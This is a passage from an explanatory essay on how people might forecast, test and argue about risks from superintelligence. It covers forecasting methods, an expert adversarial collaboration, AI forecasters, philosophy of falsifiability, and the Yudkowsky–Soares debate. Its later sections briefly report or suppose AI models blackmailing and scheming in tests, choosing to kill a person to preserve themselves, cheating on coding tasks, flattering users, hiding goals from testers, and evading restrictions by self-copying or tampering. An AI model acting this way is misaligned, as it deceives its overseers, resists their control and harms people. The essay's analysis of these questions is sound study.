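ln(*x*ₖ / *g*ₖ) + *α* Σ *x*ⱼ ln(*p*ⱼ / *x*ⱼ)

Here *x*ₖ is the share of people who chose *k*, and *g*ₖ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share. The sum runs over all answers *j*, and *p*ⱼ is this person's prediction of the share who chose *j*. The positive number *α* sets how much this person's predictions count.

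Suppose the question is whether superintelligence will exist by 2040. People typically predict that 20 percent will say yes, but 30 percent do. Those who said yes score ln(0.30/0.20), or about 0.41, for their answer, and those who said no score ln(0.70/0.80), or about −0.13. If *α* is 1, someone who predicted 30 percent loses nothing on the second part of the score, while a prediction of 20 percent loses 0.03 and a prediction of 60 percent loses 0.18.

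The first part rewards answers that are more common than people expected. This favors honesty because people reasonably treat their own opinion as a small piece of evidence about other people's. Someone who believes the answer is yes will usually expect more people to say yes than a doubter would. She therefore expects the group as a whole to underestimate how many people will say yes, and expects to score best by saying yes herself.

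Prelec's proof needs a very large group whose members start from the same assumptions about how opinions vary. *Collective Revelation* describes the usual version, in which chance determines each person's belief and everyone knows the odds. People who argue about superintelligence don't share assumptions like these.

There is some evidence that the method works in practice. Karger and colleagues cite a 2017 study which found that it made people more honest in online surveys. In a *Nature* paper that same year, Prelec and two colleagues also used the idea to find correct answers. One of their questions was whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people wrongly said "yes" and expected nearly everyone to agree. Those who knew the capital is Harrisburg said "no" and expected to be outnumbered. As a result, "no" was more common than people had predicted. Choosing such "surprisingly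 popular" answers produced about a fifth fewer errors than majority vote.

According to Overcoming Bias' *Surprising Popularity*, the method's big advantage over prediction markets is that nobody has to learn the truth later. The method can help people report their beliefs honestly or find knowledge that a few of them have, such as the capital of Pennsylvania, but it can't supply knowledge that none of them have. An answer about 2040 could be surprisingly popular merely because people who hold that view had kept quiet about it.

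### Early signs

A conditional tree connects a distant event to something that people will observe sooner. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 10 percent. She chooses a sign that might appear by 2030, thinks it has a 30 percent chance of appearing, and says that she would then raise her estimate to 20 percent. Her estimate if the sign doesn't appear, *q*, has to satisfy

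0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × *q* = 10%

so *q* is 4/0.7, or about 5.7 percent.

| By 2030 | Chance | Risk by 2100 in that case | Contribution to the total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The sign appears | 30% | 20% | 6% |
| The sign does not appear | 70% | 5.7% | 4% |
| Total | 100% | | 10% |

We can already use the arithmetic to check whether her beliefs are consistent. They would be inconsistent if she treated the sign's appearance as bad news but said that she would stay at 10 percent without it.

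We can also measure the sign's usefulness by how much it would improve her expected Brier score on the catastrophe question. At 10 percent, that score is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Learning whether the sign has appeared would lower it to 0.0857 on average. Knowing whether the catastrophe would happen would lower it to zero, so the sign provides about 5 percent of the greatest possible improvement. A more dramatic sign can be less useful if it is unlikely to appear. One that would raise her estimate to 60 percent but has only a one-in-1,000 chance of appearing provides about 0.3 percent.

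In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters to find useful indicators of extinction risk. They turned the suggestions into 75 precise questions, and eight superforecasters estimated how much each answer would change their view of the chance of extinction by 2100. The researchers compared 13 of these questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 were more informative than all ten popular ones. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones.

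Even the best of these questions would settle little. McCaslin and colleagues express a question's value as a percentage of the maximum, and the top question scored 6.3 percent. It asks whether AI will cause deaths on a large scale and meet an ineffectual response, so a yes would come only after a disaster. The best popular question scored 0.28 percent. Only eight people, all fairly skeptical about extinction from AI, supplied these ratings, and they had to judge very small probabilities quickly.

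Trees can also reveal disagreements that don't show up in a single number. Tetlock and colleagues imagine two people in 1997 who both think North Korea has an 18 percent chance of becoming a nuclear power within ten years. One thinks the regime has a 20 percent chance of surviving and a 90 percent chance of building the bomb if it does. The other thinks it has a 90 percent chance of surviving and a 20 percent chance of building the bomb if it does. If the regime survives, the first person should raise their forecast to 90 percent and the second to only 20 percent.

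But a tree makes only part of a forecast testable. Suppose someone else had given the 2030 sign an 80 percent chance. If the sign appears, that person's forecast looks about 2.7 times as good as the 30 percent forecast. Its appearance doesn't show whether 20 percent was the right estimate to move to, which can't be checked until 2100. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, has put several of these questions and the final one to the public in a series that closes in July 2100. A sign is also useful only if it comes before the event, and a fast transition could be over before anyone had checked for the sign.

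### Two months of argument

If people can't find out who is right, they might at least find out why they disagree. In an adversarial collaboration, opponents work together to design a test that both will accept. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* summarizes one that Josh Rosenberg and colleagues organized in April and May 2023.

The organizers chose 11 "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters, and 11 "concerned" experts. Over eight weeks the participants read background material, argued online and on video calls, and looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

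| Median answer | Skeptics | Concerned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI that outperforms humans in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| At least one of several severe harms from AI in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
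| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The concerned group's median started 250 times as high as the skeptics' and ended about 170 times as high. The arguments had less effect than even this small narrowing suggests, because three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates credited how governments and the public had begun to respond to AI that spring.

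Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, since each group could summarize the other's arguments well. Different expectations about the next few years don't explain much of it either. One of the best questions the participants found was whether METR or a similar organization would report by 2030 that an AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. The organizers expected the answer to close only about 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points between the median pair of opponents.

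The table suggests that the two groups disagreed more about the timing of these outcomes than about whether they would happen. Both expected very capable AI this century, and their forecasts of severe harm over a thousand years were fairly close. But they disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people at everything relevant, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the precedent of the many large animals that died out after humans arrived.

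The concerned group trusted multi-step theoretical arguments more than the skeptics did. A commenter on Forecasting Research Institute's post suggested that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to rely on theory, because there is no historical example. Another agreed that this was probably the explanation, but said that long arguments about the future are usually wrong. This commenter found it very telling that these arguments had failed to persuade people with good forecasting records. The skeptics' resistance is some evidence against the arguments, but most of the skeptics had earned their records on short-range questions, and superforecasters later underestimated AI progress more than experts did.

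Small changes of mind are common in these projects. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scientists who had taken part in them. About 34 percent said they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24 percent reported no change, and 41 percent gave answers the researchers classed as complicated.

### Keeping people to their word

An agreed test settles little if the losing side can explain the result away. Tetlock and colleagues therefore propose "Lakatosian scorecards", named after Imre Lakatos, a philosopher who studied how scientists defend their theories. Before a study begins, each side has to describe the other's position to the other's satisfaction, estimate how likely each result is, and commit to how far each result would change its mind. Reviewers then grade both sides on "threat deflection", which is how forcefully they dismiss awkward results,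 and "generativity", which is how readily they turn those results into new predictions that could fail.

For example, Tetlock and colleagues imagine a study of whether expertise helps with forecasts more than 25 years ahead. Skeptics give a 10 percent chance that experts will show a sizeable advantage, and optimists give it 50 percent. An observer who initially found the two sides equally credible should put the probability that the optimists are right at 83 percent if the advantage appears and 36 percent if it doesn't. If the advantage appears and the skeptics complain that the questions were too easy, they can still earn a good grade by helping to design a harder study. They get a failing grade if they go back on their bet without offering a testable reason.

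Tetlock and colleagues accept that the grades are partly subjective, and that what one reviewer sees as dogmatism another may see as reasonable caution. The scorecards are a proposal, so nobody knows yet how well they would work on a heated subject. They also require results that the two sides predict differently, and Rosenberg's participants found only weak ones in two months. The scorecards may be most useful as a written record, because someone who has said in 2026 what would change their mind will find it harder to say something else in 2030.

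### Forecasters that can take an old test

AI systems have recently become some of the best forecasters. In September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, Hindustan Times reports. One man in Texas built the winner in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute had announced that AI had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench, its regularly updated test. Telling the Future (2026), a newsletter whose author works with an AI forecasting company, says parity here means "statistically indistinguishable", and likens the tournaments more to exhibition matches than to strict head-to-head contests. Hindustan Times also notes that the people who enter Metaculus's contests are not necessarily the world's best forecasters. AI forecasters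 still make mistakes with probability and, like people, are sometimes overconfident.

AI forecasters are especially useful for research because they can be tested on old questions. A developer gives the system a question from last year and only the documents that existed then, compares its forecast with the known outcome, changes its instructions and tries again. This doesn't work with human forecasters, who can't be made to forget how an election turned out. A research team can score thousands of AI forecasts in the time a forecasting tournament takes to settle one question.

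Testing forecasts on past events works only if the underlying model hasn't already learned the outcomes. Withholding later documents is not enough if the model's training data covered the same events, so fair questions have to concern events after that data ends. For current models, that leaves months or a few years. Astral Codex Ten describes the ideal long-range test, in which researchers would remove an AI's knowledge of modern events and have it forecast them. Testing 25-year forecasts this way would require a model with no information from after about 2001. It would have far less training data than today's models, so its failures might reflect that shortage more than the difficulty of the questions.

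The Astral Codex Ten post, which draws on conversations at the Forecasting Research Institute, also reports that AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the institute tested them about a year earlier. In 2026 the institute's experts thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions, though they expect gradual improvement. The institute is now using Freeciv, a computer strategy game, to study cause and effect. Researchers can load a saved game, change a single decision and play on many times, which gives them the answers that the mask example lacked. A game is far simpler than the world, but the experiments may show how much less accurate forecasters are on causal questions than on ordinary ones.

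AI forecasters have also been poor at forecasting AI. In the summer of 2026, top humans and top AI systems gave only a 5 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and it did. Telling an AI forecaster to assume fast progress doesn't help. According to the institute's experts, the forecaster just raises all its AI-related estimates without working out what would follow from that assumption.

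Nobody knows how much better AI forecasters can get. Weather forecasts become no better than chance after about 15 days because the atmosphere is chaotic, according to Hindustan Times. If AI forecasters stop improving soon, they may have reached a similar limit for world events. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* gives about a 70 percent chance that they will instead go far beyond the best humans. It suggests that questions such as whether AI will take most jobs by 2050 may depend less on chance than a sports match does, so a forecaster who understood AI and economics well enough could nearly answer them.

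Better AI forecasters would still need to be judged against a known answer. They could even make reciprocal scoring useless, because copies of one model can predict one another's forecasts almost perfectly without researching the question.

### Should governments use these numbers?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think it cannot. In *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), they considered three ways to arrive at a probability. The first is to count similar past events, as an insurer does with car accidents, but no past events are similar enough to extinction by AI. The second is to calculate it from a well-tested theory, but none exists. The third is personal judgment, which they regarded as a feeling expressed as a number.

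They also argued that a good record on ordinary questions doesn't show that someone can estimate tiny risks, partly because the Brier score barely penalizes errors about rare disasters. A forecaster who says 1 percent whenever the true chance is one in 10,000 exaggerates the risk a hundredfold, but loses only about 0.0001 points per question. Detecting the error would take an enormous number of questions.

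Narayanan and Kapoor argued partly on grounds of political legitimacy. A government that restricts what people may do must, in their view, give them a justification they can examine, and a guess that reasonable people reject doesn't qualify. They recommended that governments address the danger with policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk turned out to be negligible.

In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts on average gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if nobody added further safeguards. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in damage or the collapse of democratic norms. Those answers imply an average of at least 1.8 catastrophic outcomes by 2030, although a single event might count under several headings. People can compare that number with what happens only if nobody adds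 further safeguards, because the forecasts don't cover any other case.

Those who defend using the numbers argue, like those who prefer best guesses to ranges, that people have to decide anyway. Some add that scientists can wait until the evidence convinces nearly everyone, while a government may have to choose earlier. The exact figure may not matter. One of Rosenberg's skeptics thought that a 1 percent chance of most people dying called for the same response as a 25 percent chance.

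That last reply is right about some policies. Suppose a safety rule would remove a tenth of the risk, and count a catastrophe as the death of all 8 billion people. The rule would then prevent about 1 million expected deaths under the skeptics' final estimate of 0.12 percent, and 160 million under the concerned group's 20 percent. If the lower figure justifies the rule's cost, so does the higher one, so the two groups need to settle their dispute only for much more costly rules, such as a long halt to AI development. But nobody has measured whether any rule would remove a tenth of the risk, and that guess is as hard to check as the others.

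*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, suggests reporting ignorance separately. Imagine a die with a star on one side, two blank sides and three sides that nobody has seen. The "belief" that a star will come up is 1/6, because only one side is known to have a star. The "plausibility" is 4/6, because the three unseen sides might have stars too. These two numbers describe what we know about the die better than a single number would. For extinction by AI, a strict user of the method might have to report a belief near 0 and a plausibility near 1, which would be candid but wouldn't help in choosing a policy.

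Narayanan and Kapoor developed their alternative in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, and recommend that governments make society more resilient and treat reducing uncertainty as a goal in itself, for instance by collecting better evidence about how people use AI and what goes wrong. Governments can do much of this without agreeing on a probability. But the approach depends on the transition being slow enough for people to learn from their early mistakes, which is also a forecast that nobody can check yet.

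## Is a claim unscientific if it cannot be tested in time?

People on every side of the debate about superintelligence accuse their opponents of making untestable claims. This can mean that no observation could ever count against a claim, or that the test will come too late. Bertrand Russell pointed out in 1921 that the world might have begun five minutes ago, complete with fossils and everyone's memories. That idea is untestable in the first sense because it fits every possible observation. Edmond Halley predicted in 1705 that a comet seen in 1682 would return around the end of 1758. He died in 1742, too early to see the test, but a German farmer saw the comet on Christmas Day 1758.

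Nobody thinks Halley's forecast that a comet would return was unscientific before the comet came back. Most claims about how a superintelligence will behave are like his forecast, because events could contradict them. Unlike his forecast, though, they bear on decisions about AI that people have to make before the claims can be tested.

### What Popper asked of a theory

The philosopher Karl Popper proposed in 1934 that a theory is scientific only if it is falsifiable, meaning that it rules out some possible observation. He admired general relativity because it would have been seriously undermined if starlight had not bent near the Sun during the 1919 eclipse. He thought the psychologist Alfred Adler took no such risk. Popper imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it, and another who gives his life trying to save the child. Adler could explain both by feelings of inferiority,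 since the first man needed to prove that he dared to commit a crime and the second that he dared to attempt a rescue.

Whether a claim is falsifiable depends on its wording. "A superintelligence will one day kill everyone" gives no date, so no number of uneventful years can refute it. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, is falsifiable. It would be false if someone built a superintelligence by anything like present methods and people were still alive long afterward. "People will survive the first superintelligence" is falsifiable too, although nobody would be left to see it refuted. The last two claims therefore meet Popper's logical criterion, so the objection to them has to be that the test comes too late.

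In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), the physicist Alvin Weinberg called questions of this kind trans-scientific, meaning that people can ask them in the language of science but science cannot answer them. His best-known example was the effect of weak radiation on mice. If harm is proportional to dose, experiments at high doses imply that 150 millirem raises the mutation rate by half a percent. To check this directly with 95 percent confidence, researchers would need about 8 billion mice, so nobody will do the experiment, even though it is logically and physically possible.

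Weinberg also discussed the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident, which people could measure directly only by running roughly a thousand reactors for ten thousand years. He thought scientists should start by making clear where their science stops, and that the public should help decide the rest. He did not conclude that questions beyond that limit were meaningless or that governments should ignore them. Questions about the first seconds of superintelligence are trans-scientific in this sense, at least until those seconds happen.

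### Can anyone predict future knowledge?

Popper had another argument that seems to rule out all forecasts of superintelligence. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he reasoned that new knowledge strongly affects history, and that nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will come to know. He concluded that nobody can predict the course of history to the extent that it depends on new knowledge. The second premise is plausible because predicting a discovery in full means making it. For example, anyone who predicted the full counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture would already have found it. Popper applied the argument to calculating machines as well as people, so a superintelligence could not foresee all its own discoveries either.

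The argument does rule out some action predictions. If a superintelligence's plan relies on chemistry that nobody knows yet, nobody can describe it today. But people can predict that someone will find an answer without knowing what the answer is. The survey respondents who forecast that AI would score 40 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2025 were almost exactly right, though few of them could have solved the problems. Popper himself accepted forecasts that certain developments will occur under certain conditions, as in economics.

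His argument also applies to optimists. Someone who is sure that researchers will find a reliable safety method before the transition is forecasting future knowledge.

### Claims face tests in bundles

When a prediction fails, we can deduce that at least one of the premises behind it was false, but not which one. The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that physicists never test a hypothesis alone, because they need other assumptions to derive a prediction from it. The philosopher W. V. Quine extended this argument to all knowledge in 1951, and philosophers now call the idea the Duhem–Quine thesis.

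By the 1840s, for example, Uranus had strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted. Either the theory was wrong or astronomers did not know all the planets. Urbain Le Verrier assumed there was an unseen planet and calculated where it should be, and in 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of that position. He later proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit, but Vulcan does not exist, and the error was in Newton's theory.

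The theory that training gives AIs goals their makers did not intend implies little about today's chatbots until someone adds assumptions about how capable the AI is, whether it can tell that it is being tested, and whether it would gain anything by misbehaving now. A pessimist can explain good behavior by changing one of those assumptions, and an optimist can explain bad behavior by saying that the test was contrived. Either may be right, as Le Verrier was when he explained the irregularities in Uranus's orbit by proposing an unseen planet, Neptune, instead of rejecting Newton's theory.

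Imre Lakatos proposed a way to distinguish good repairs from bad ones. He judged a whole research program over time and allowed its supporters to protect its central ideas by adjusting other assumptions. The program is progressive if the adjusted theory makes new predictions and at least some of them come true. It is degenerating if its supporters only explain events after they happen. Newton's program counts as progressive because it led to successful predictions of Neptune and the return of Halley's comet. Lakatos thought Marxism had degenerated, because its followers predicted revolutions in the most industrialized countries and later had to explain why they came elsewhere.

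Lakatos set no deadline for abandoning a degenerating research program, since it might recover. That is reasonable for astronomers, who can wait, but it is little help to someone who must decide this year whether to build an AI.

### How much is good behavior worth as evidence?

Probability lets us say how much each observation should change our minds, so we don't have to label a whole theory testable or untestable. Take a benign theory, on which training gives AI models roughly the goals their makers intended, and a rival, on which it gives them goals that would be dangerous in a much more capable system. Suppose the chance that a model behaves well in some test is 0.95 on the benign theory and 0.80 on the rival, and that we start with an even split between them. After one good result, the probability of the benign theory is

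(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80) = 0.54

The result is evidence for the benign theory, but it raises that theory's probability only from 50 to 54 percent because the result was also likely under the rival theory. A bad result has a probability of 0.05 under the benign theory and 0.20 under the rival, so it would have lowered the benign theory's probability from 50 to 20 percent.

If every result were independent, we could multiply these small effects. Ten good results in a row would raise the probability of the benign theory to 85 percent, and 27 would raise it to 99 percent. Since people use AI models many millions of times a day, we would soon settle the question.

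But similar results often share a cause. Suppose that, on the rival theory, 80 percent of models hide their goals in every test and the other 20 percent misbehave in every test. Suppose also that, on the benign theory, 95 percent behave well in every test and 5 percent have a fault that shows in every test. The probabilities of passing a single test are still 0.80 and 0.95, but a model that passes one test will pass them all, so further results add no evidence.

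Some cases fall in between. Suppose that on the rival theory 60 percent of models never slip and 40 percent slip half the time, while on the benign theory those shares are 90 and 10 percent. The chance of one good result is again 0.80 on the rival theory and 0.95 on the benign theory.

| Good results in a row | All independent | Some models slip half the time | The first result settles the rest |
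| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 54% | 54% | 54% |
| 10 | 85% | 60% | 54% |
| 27 | 99% | 60% | 54% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 60% | 54% |

In the middle case, no number of good results can raise our confidence in the benign theory above 60 percent. A single new kind of test could raise it much further if the theories predicted different results. For example, if a good result had a probability of 0.95 on the benign theory and only 0.10 on the rival, one such result would raise our confidence in the benign theory from 50 to about 90 percent.

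### The charge against Yudkowsky and Soares

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of offering an untestable theory. The three have a stake in the dispute, since they founded the AI company Mechanize and open by saying that their critics think their work will destroy the world. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AIs trained by anything like present methods will have preferences very different from human ones, and that once they are powerful enough, they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing what they want.

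Barnett and colleagues say it would be unreasonable to demand a hostile superintelligence as proof, but they want the theory to make predictions about earlier systems too. They call a theory that makes predictions only about future superintelligence "functionally unfalsifiable". They also complain that Yudkowsky and Soares explain each new finding after the fact, which is close to what Lakatos meant by degeneration.

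The book's online supplement does offer evidence from existing systems. It lists six kinds of episode:

- a Claude model that blackmailed people and schemed in tests
- several models that chose to kill a person in an invented scenario to preserve themselves
- a model that regularly cheated on programming tasks
- the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler"
- ChatGPT flattering its users after an update
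- chatbots that drove users into delusion or suicide

Yudkowsky and Soares think we would expect these episodes if AIs had alien drives. Barnett and colleagues reply that the episodes are rare, and that all six are recognizably human failings and so fit a theory of human-like drives better.

A commenter called S.K. replies with examples that look less human, such as GPT-4o's obsession with spirals. S.K. adds that Grok's outburst apparently followed an instruction from the company's own staff, not a hostile user's trick, and that human-like drives would be little comfort because humans have committed genocide. That last point is fair, but in making it S.K. defends the conclusion that AI is dangerous by giving up the claim that its drives are alien. Since models learn from human writing, both theories allow misbehavior that looks human, so the six episodes are weak evidence for choosing between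 them.

Barnett and colleagues think the good behavior is stronger evidence. People use AIs every day in situations that the training data never covered, and rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI's friendly talk is weak evidence about its goals, because developers kept training it until it talked that way. S.K. adds that no current model could survive without people or take over, so none would gain anything by trying.

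These answers are reasonable, but a pessimist who uses them to dismiss good behavior as evidence must dismiss bad behavior too. In the example above, a pessimist could raise the rival theory's chance of good behavior from 0.80 to 0.95, so that good results no longer counted against it. Bad results would then be no more likely on the rival theory than on the benign one, so the six episodes would no longer support the rival theory. A pessimist can say that good behavior is weak evidence and bad behavior strong evidence, as the original numbers imply, but not that only bad behavior is evidence.

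Barnett and colleagues compare the pessimists' reasoning to suspicion of a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. The cookies might be poisoned, and one could even say that most possible goals involving cookies are not generous, but we eat them unless we have specific evidence of a plot. That is sensible because extremely few people who share food are poisoners. Being offered cookies is almost no evidence either way, since a poisoner would offer them too. The analogy therefore depends on how likely we thought poisoning was beforehand, and nobody has a comparable record of highly capable AIs.

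Barnett and colleagues do give a separate reason to start with a low probability. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which shaped people to have children but left them with a taste for ice cream. Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution could adjust only the genome, whereas training adjusts every connection in the network directly, which is more like learning in a brain. They argue that an AI's behavior should therefore follow its training closely, just as children raised to think lending at interest is wrong usually grow up thinking so. A commenter on a forum copy of their essay objects that developers don't use that access very precisely, but pick a simple score and a standard rule for adjusting the network, and see what works. Researchers can study this disagreement in existing models, whatever we decide about falsifiability.

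### Does the charge apply to optimists too?

Some defenders of the pessimists argue that falsifiability is a comparison between two theories. If the pessimist and the optimist expect the same observations until the transition, no earlier observation can favor either theory. It would then be a mistake to reject the pessimist's theory as untestable and accept the optimist's, because both are equally untestable.

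Critics object that falsifiability, in the ordinary sense, applies to a single claim, and that a claim can be unfalsifiable even if its denial is falsifiable. For example, a burst tomorrow would refute "this dam will never burst", but no number of days without a burst can refute "this dam will burst some day". Defenders reply that those days still count as evidence once people state probabilities. If one person gives the dam a 1 percent chance of bursting each year and another gives it no chance, 50 years without a burst are about 1.65 times as likely on the second view. Someone who initially thought the two views equally likely should then give the second a probability of about 62 percent.

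The critics are right about what "unscientific" usually means, but the defenders are right that untestability alone is no reason to prefer the optimist's prediction. Unlike the prediction about the dam, the book's claim is conditional, like Good's explosion argument. It describes what would happen if a superintelligence were built, so years without one do not test it.

A stronger objection is that anyone who can predict the final outcome with near certainty ought to be able to predict some of what happens before it. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth in ten years can say where to point a telescope next month. Forecasts of the climate in 2100 likewise come with forecasts for 2040 and 2070.

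Defenders answer that an endpoint is sometimes easier to predict than the path to it. Nobody can say when a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but the chance that it lasts an hour is only about one in 10^18. A spectator who can't predict the moves of a chess game can still predict that a champion will beat an amateur. This is true, but these predictions are based on many observations of atoms and chess games, and nobody has observed a transition to superintelligence.

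Predicting only the endpoint is not a fault in itself, but near certainty about it needs support from a theory that has succeeded elsewhere. The objection is therefore much stronger against a claim that disaster is 99 percent likely than against a claim that it is 10 percent likely.

### What did each side predict in advance?

Both sides have made some checkable predictions. Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *The Power of Intelligence* implies that an AI could earn money and do interesting things over the internet without a robot body. This turned out to be right, but it was only a claim about what is possible, so a failure by 2026 would not have refuted it. In his early writing, he also expected a small team to reach advanced AI through clever algorithms, and he gave too little weight to neural networks and huge amounts of computing. Barnett and colleagues add that he and Soares did not anticipate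 language models or how easily developers would make them behave in a friendly way.

Some people credit Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, with foreseeing that AIs would exploit loopholes in their training goals. A commenter on Barnett and colleagues' essay points out that researchers had seen this before the institute existed. In a 1998 experiment, a program learned to ride a simulated bicycle toward a target. The researchers rewarded it for moving closer but didn't penalize it for moving away, so it rode in circles near its starting point and kept collecting rewards. A prediction made after such results is not new in Lakatos's sense.

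Omohundro's 2008 prediction that advanced AIs would try to preserve themselves is a better candidate, because some models have since done so in artificial tests. But those models were trained on human writing and might be imitating how often people write about wanting to live, whereas Omohundro's argument did not depend on imitation.

Direct bets between the two sides are rare. On a forum, Bensinger, who works at MIRI, quotes a comment complaining that attempts to arrange bets about existential risk went almost nowhere. One attempt did produce a pair of forecasts about the International Mathematical Olympiad. Christiano, who expected smoother progress, gave AI an 8 percent chance of winning gold by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16 percent. AI systems reached the gold standard in July 2025, and Yudkowsky had given that result at least twice the probability that Christiano had. But these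 forecasts were about how quickly AI would improve, so they didn't test predictions about what it would want.

Many people who dismissed the danger also thought human-level AI was far away, and progress has since been much faster than most forecasters expected. In 2025, Barnett and colleagues made more specific predictions. They expected a middle stage in which AIs can resist control in some situations but cannot take over, and thought the most plausible future risks were those with precedents in existing systems, such as flattery and exploiting loopholes in rewards. The first prediction is useful because people could observe the middle stage before superintelligence arrives. However, most pessimists could accept that this stage will occur and still expect disaster after it.

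None of these predictions provides much evidence about whose theory of AI goals is right. To get that evidence, both sides would have to choose an experiment on existing models and state in advance how likely they consider each result, as in the Lakatosian scorecards described earlier.

### Could a mathematical model settle it?

Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, suggest that present scientific methods may be unable to detect the risk of human extinction from AI, whether or not it is real. They examine the hypothesis that virtually any goal will lead to human extinction if an AI pursues it to the extreme. They call this Extinction-level Goodhart's Law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, known for the idea that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. They take no position on whether the hypothesis is true.

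Nobody should run an experiment to test whether a powerful AI with an inexact goal would cause human extinction, unless they already know that it would not. Kovarik and colleagues therefore ask what a mathematical model would need in order to examine the usual argument that it would. The argument is that people cannot specify their values exactly, that an AI with an inexact goal would have reason to take the world apart for resources, that people need that world to live in, and that a powerful enough AI could get around any restrictions on it.

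They explain their method with a rocket. Alice aims a rocket straight at the Moon, and Bob says it will miss because the Moon will have moved. A model in which the Moon stands still can't be used to judge Bob's argument, even if it gets everything else right. A model for judging the argument about AI has to meet five conditions:

- It represents things people care about, such as "harm", as complicated arrangements of simpler parts. If the AI has an action labeled "harm", its designers can simply forbid that action.
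- The AI can modify or dismantle almost anything.
- Some outcome represents human extinction.
- The AI has at least one way around restrictions, such as persuading other agents, copying itself, tampering with the restrictions or using effects its designers did not know about.
- Its builders made a real attempt to represent the world accurately.

Many existing test environments fail because nothing in them could represent extinction. In others, a designer can rule out the bad outcome with a simple formula. Each condition makes the model more complicated, and a model that met all five would probably be too complex for even an outstanding team to find the AI's best strategy and prove it optimal. People would then have to rely on experiments, and informative ones might require building increasingly powerful AI.

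Kovarik and colleagues present this as a possibility and have not proved that no manageable model exists. They also note that the hypothesis concerns unlimited pursuit of a goal, which may be unachievable, and that researchers might be able to split the problem into parts and study them separately. If they are right about the difficulty, we should expect to have no rigorous proof of the danger whether or not it is real, so the lack of proof is not evidence for either side.

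### When nobody can find another explanation

Some physicists work on theories that may go untested for generations. String theory, which tries to describe gravity and all the known particles together, is the best-known case. Many physicists trust it even though no experiment has confirmed it. In *The No Alternatives Argument*, Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2015) ask whether failing to find any other theory can be a good reason to trust the one we have.

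They argue that failing to find alternatives to a theory can support it, under certain conditions. If capable people search hard for alternatives and find none, there are probably few to find, which makes the known theory more likely to be right. Suppose there are either one or nine undiscovered rivals, with equal probability, and the known theory is as likely to be right as each rival. Before the search, its chance of being right is 50 percent if there is one rival and 10 percent if there are nine, for an average of 30 percent. The table shows what happens if a search finds nothing.

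| Chance that the search would find any given rival | Known theory's chance of being right after the search fails |
| --- | --- |
| 1 percent | 31 percent |
| 20 percent | 44 percent |

A failed search is therefore good evidence that there are few rivals only if it would probably have found at least one had there been many. If there were nine rivals, the more thorough search would find at least one 87 percent of the time, and the less thorough search only 9 percent.

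Dawid (2017), in *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics*, accepts that no non-empirical argument has ever settled a scientific question, and that the no-alternatives argument has not been shown to give a theory much support on its own. He combines it with two other arguments, that the theory unexpectedly explains things nobody designed it to explain and that similar theories in the same field have tended to succeed. *Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment* (2023) calls the possibility of alternatives nobody has thought of the obvious weakness of the no-alternatives argument.

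Other critics object to relying on such arguments at all. The physicist Carlo Rovelli warns in *The dangers of non-empirical confirmation* (2016) that people's beliefs blind them, and says that string theorists call their theory "the only game in town" although it has rivals. *No alternative to proliferation* (2017) says that cautious scientists usually claim only that a theory is the best available. Van Basshuysen (2015) argues that the proof by Dawid and colleagues would not convince an empiricist who did not already accept confirmation without data. The philosopher Tushar Menon argues that the proof carries weight only if the starting probabilities for the number of rivals are implausible. *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* replies that the required probabilities are plausible in a successful research field.

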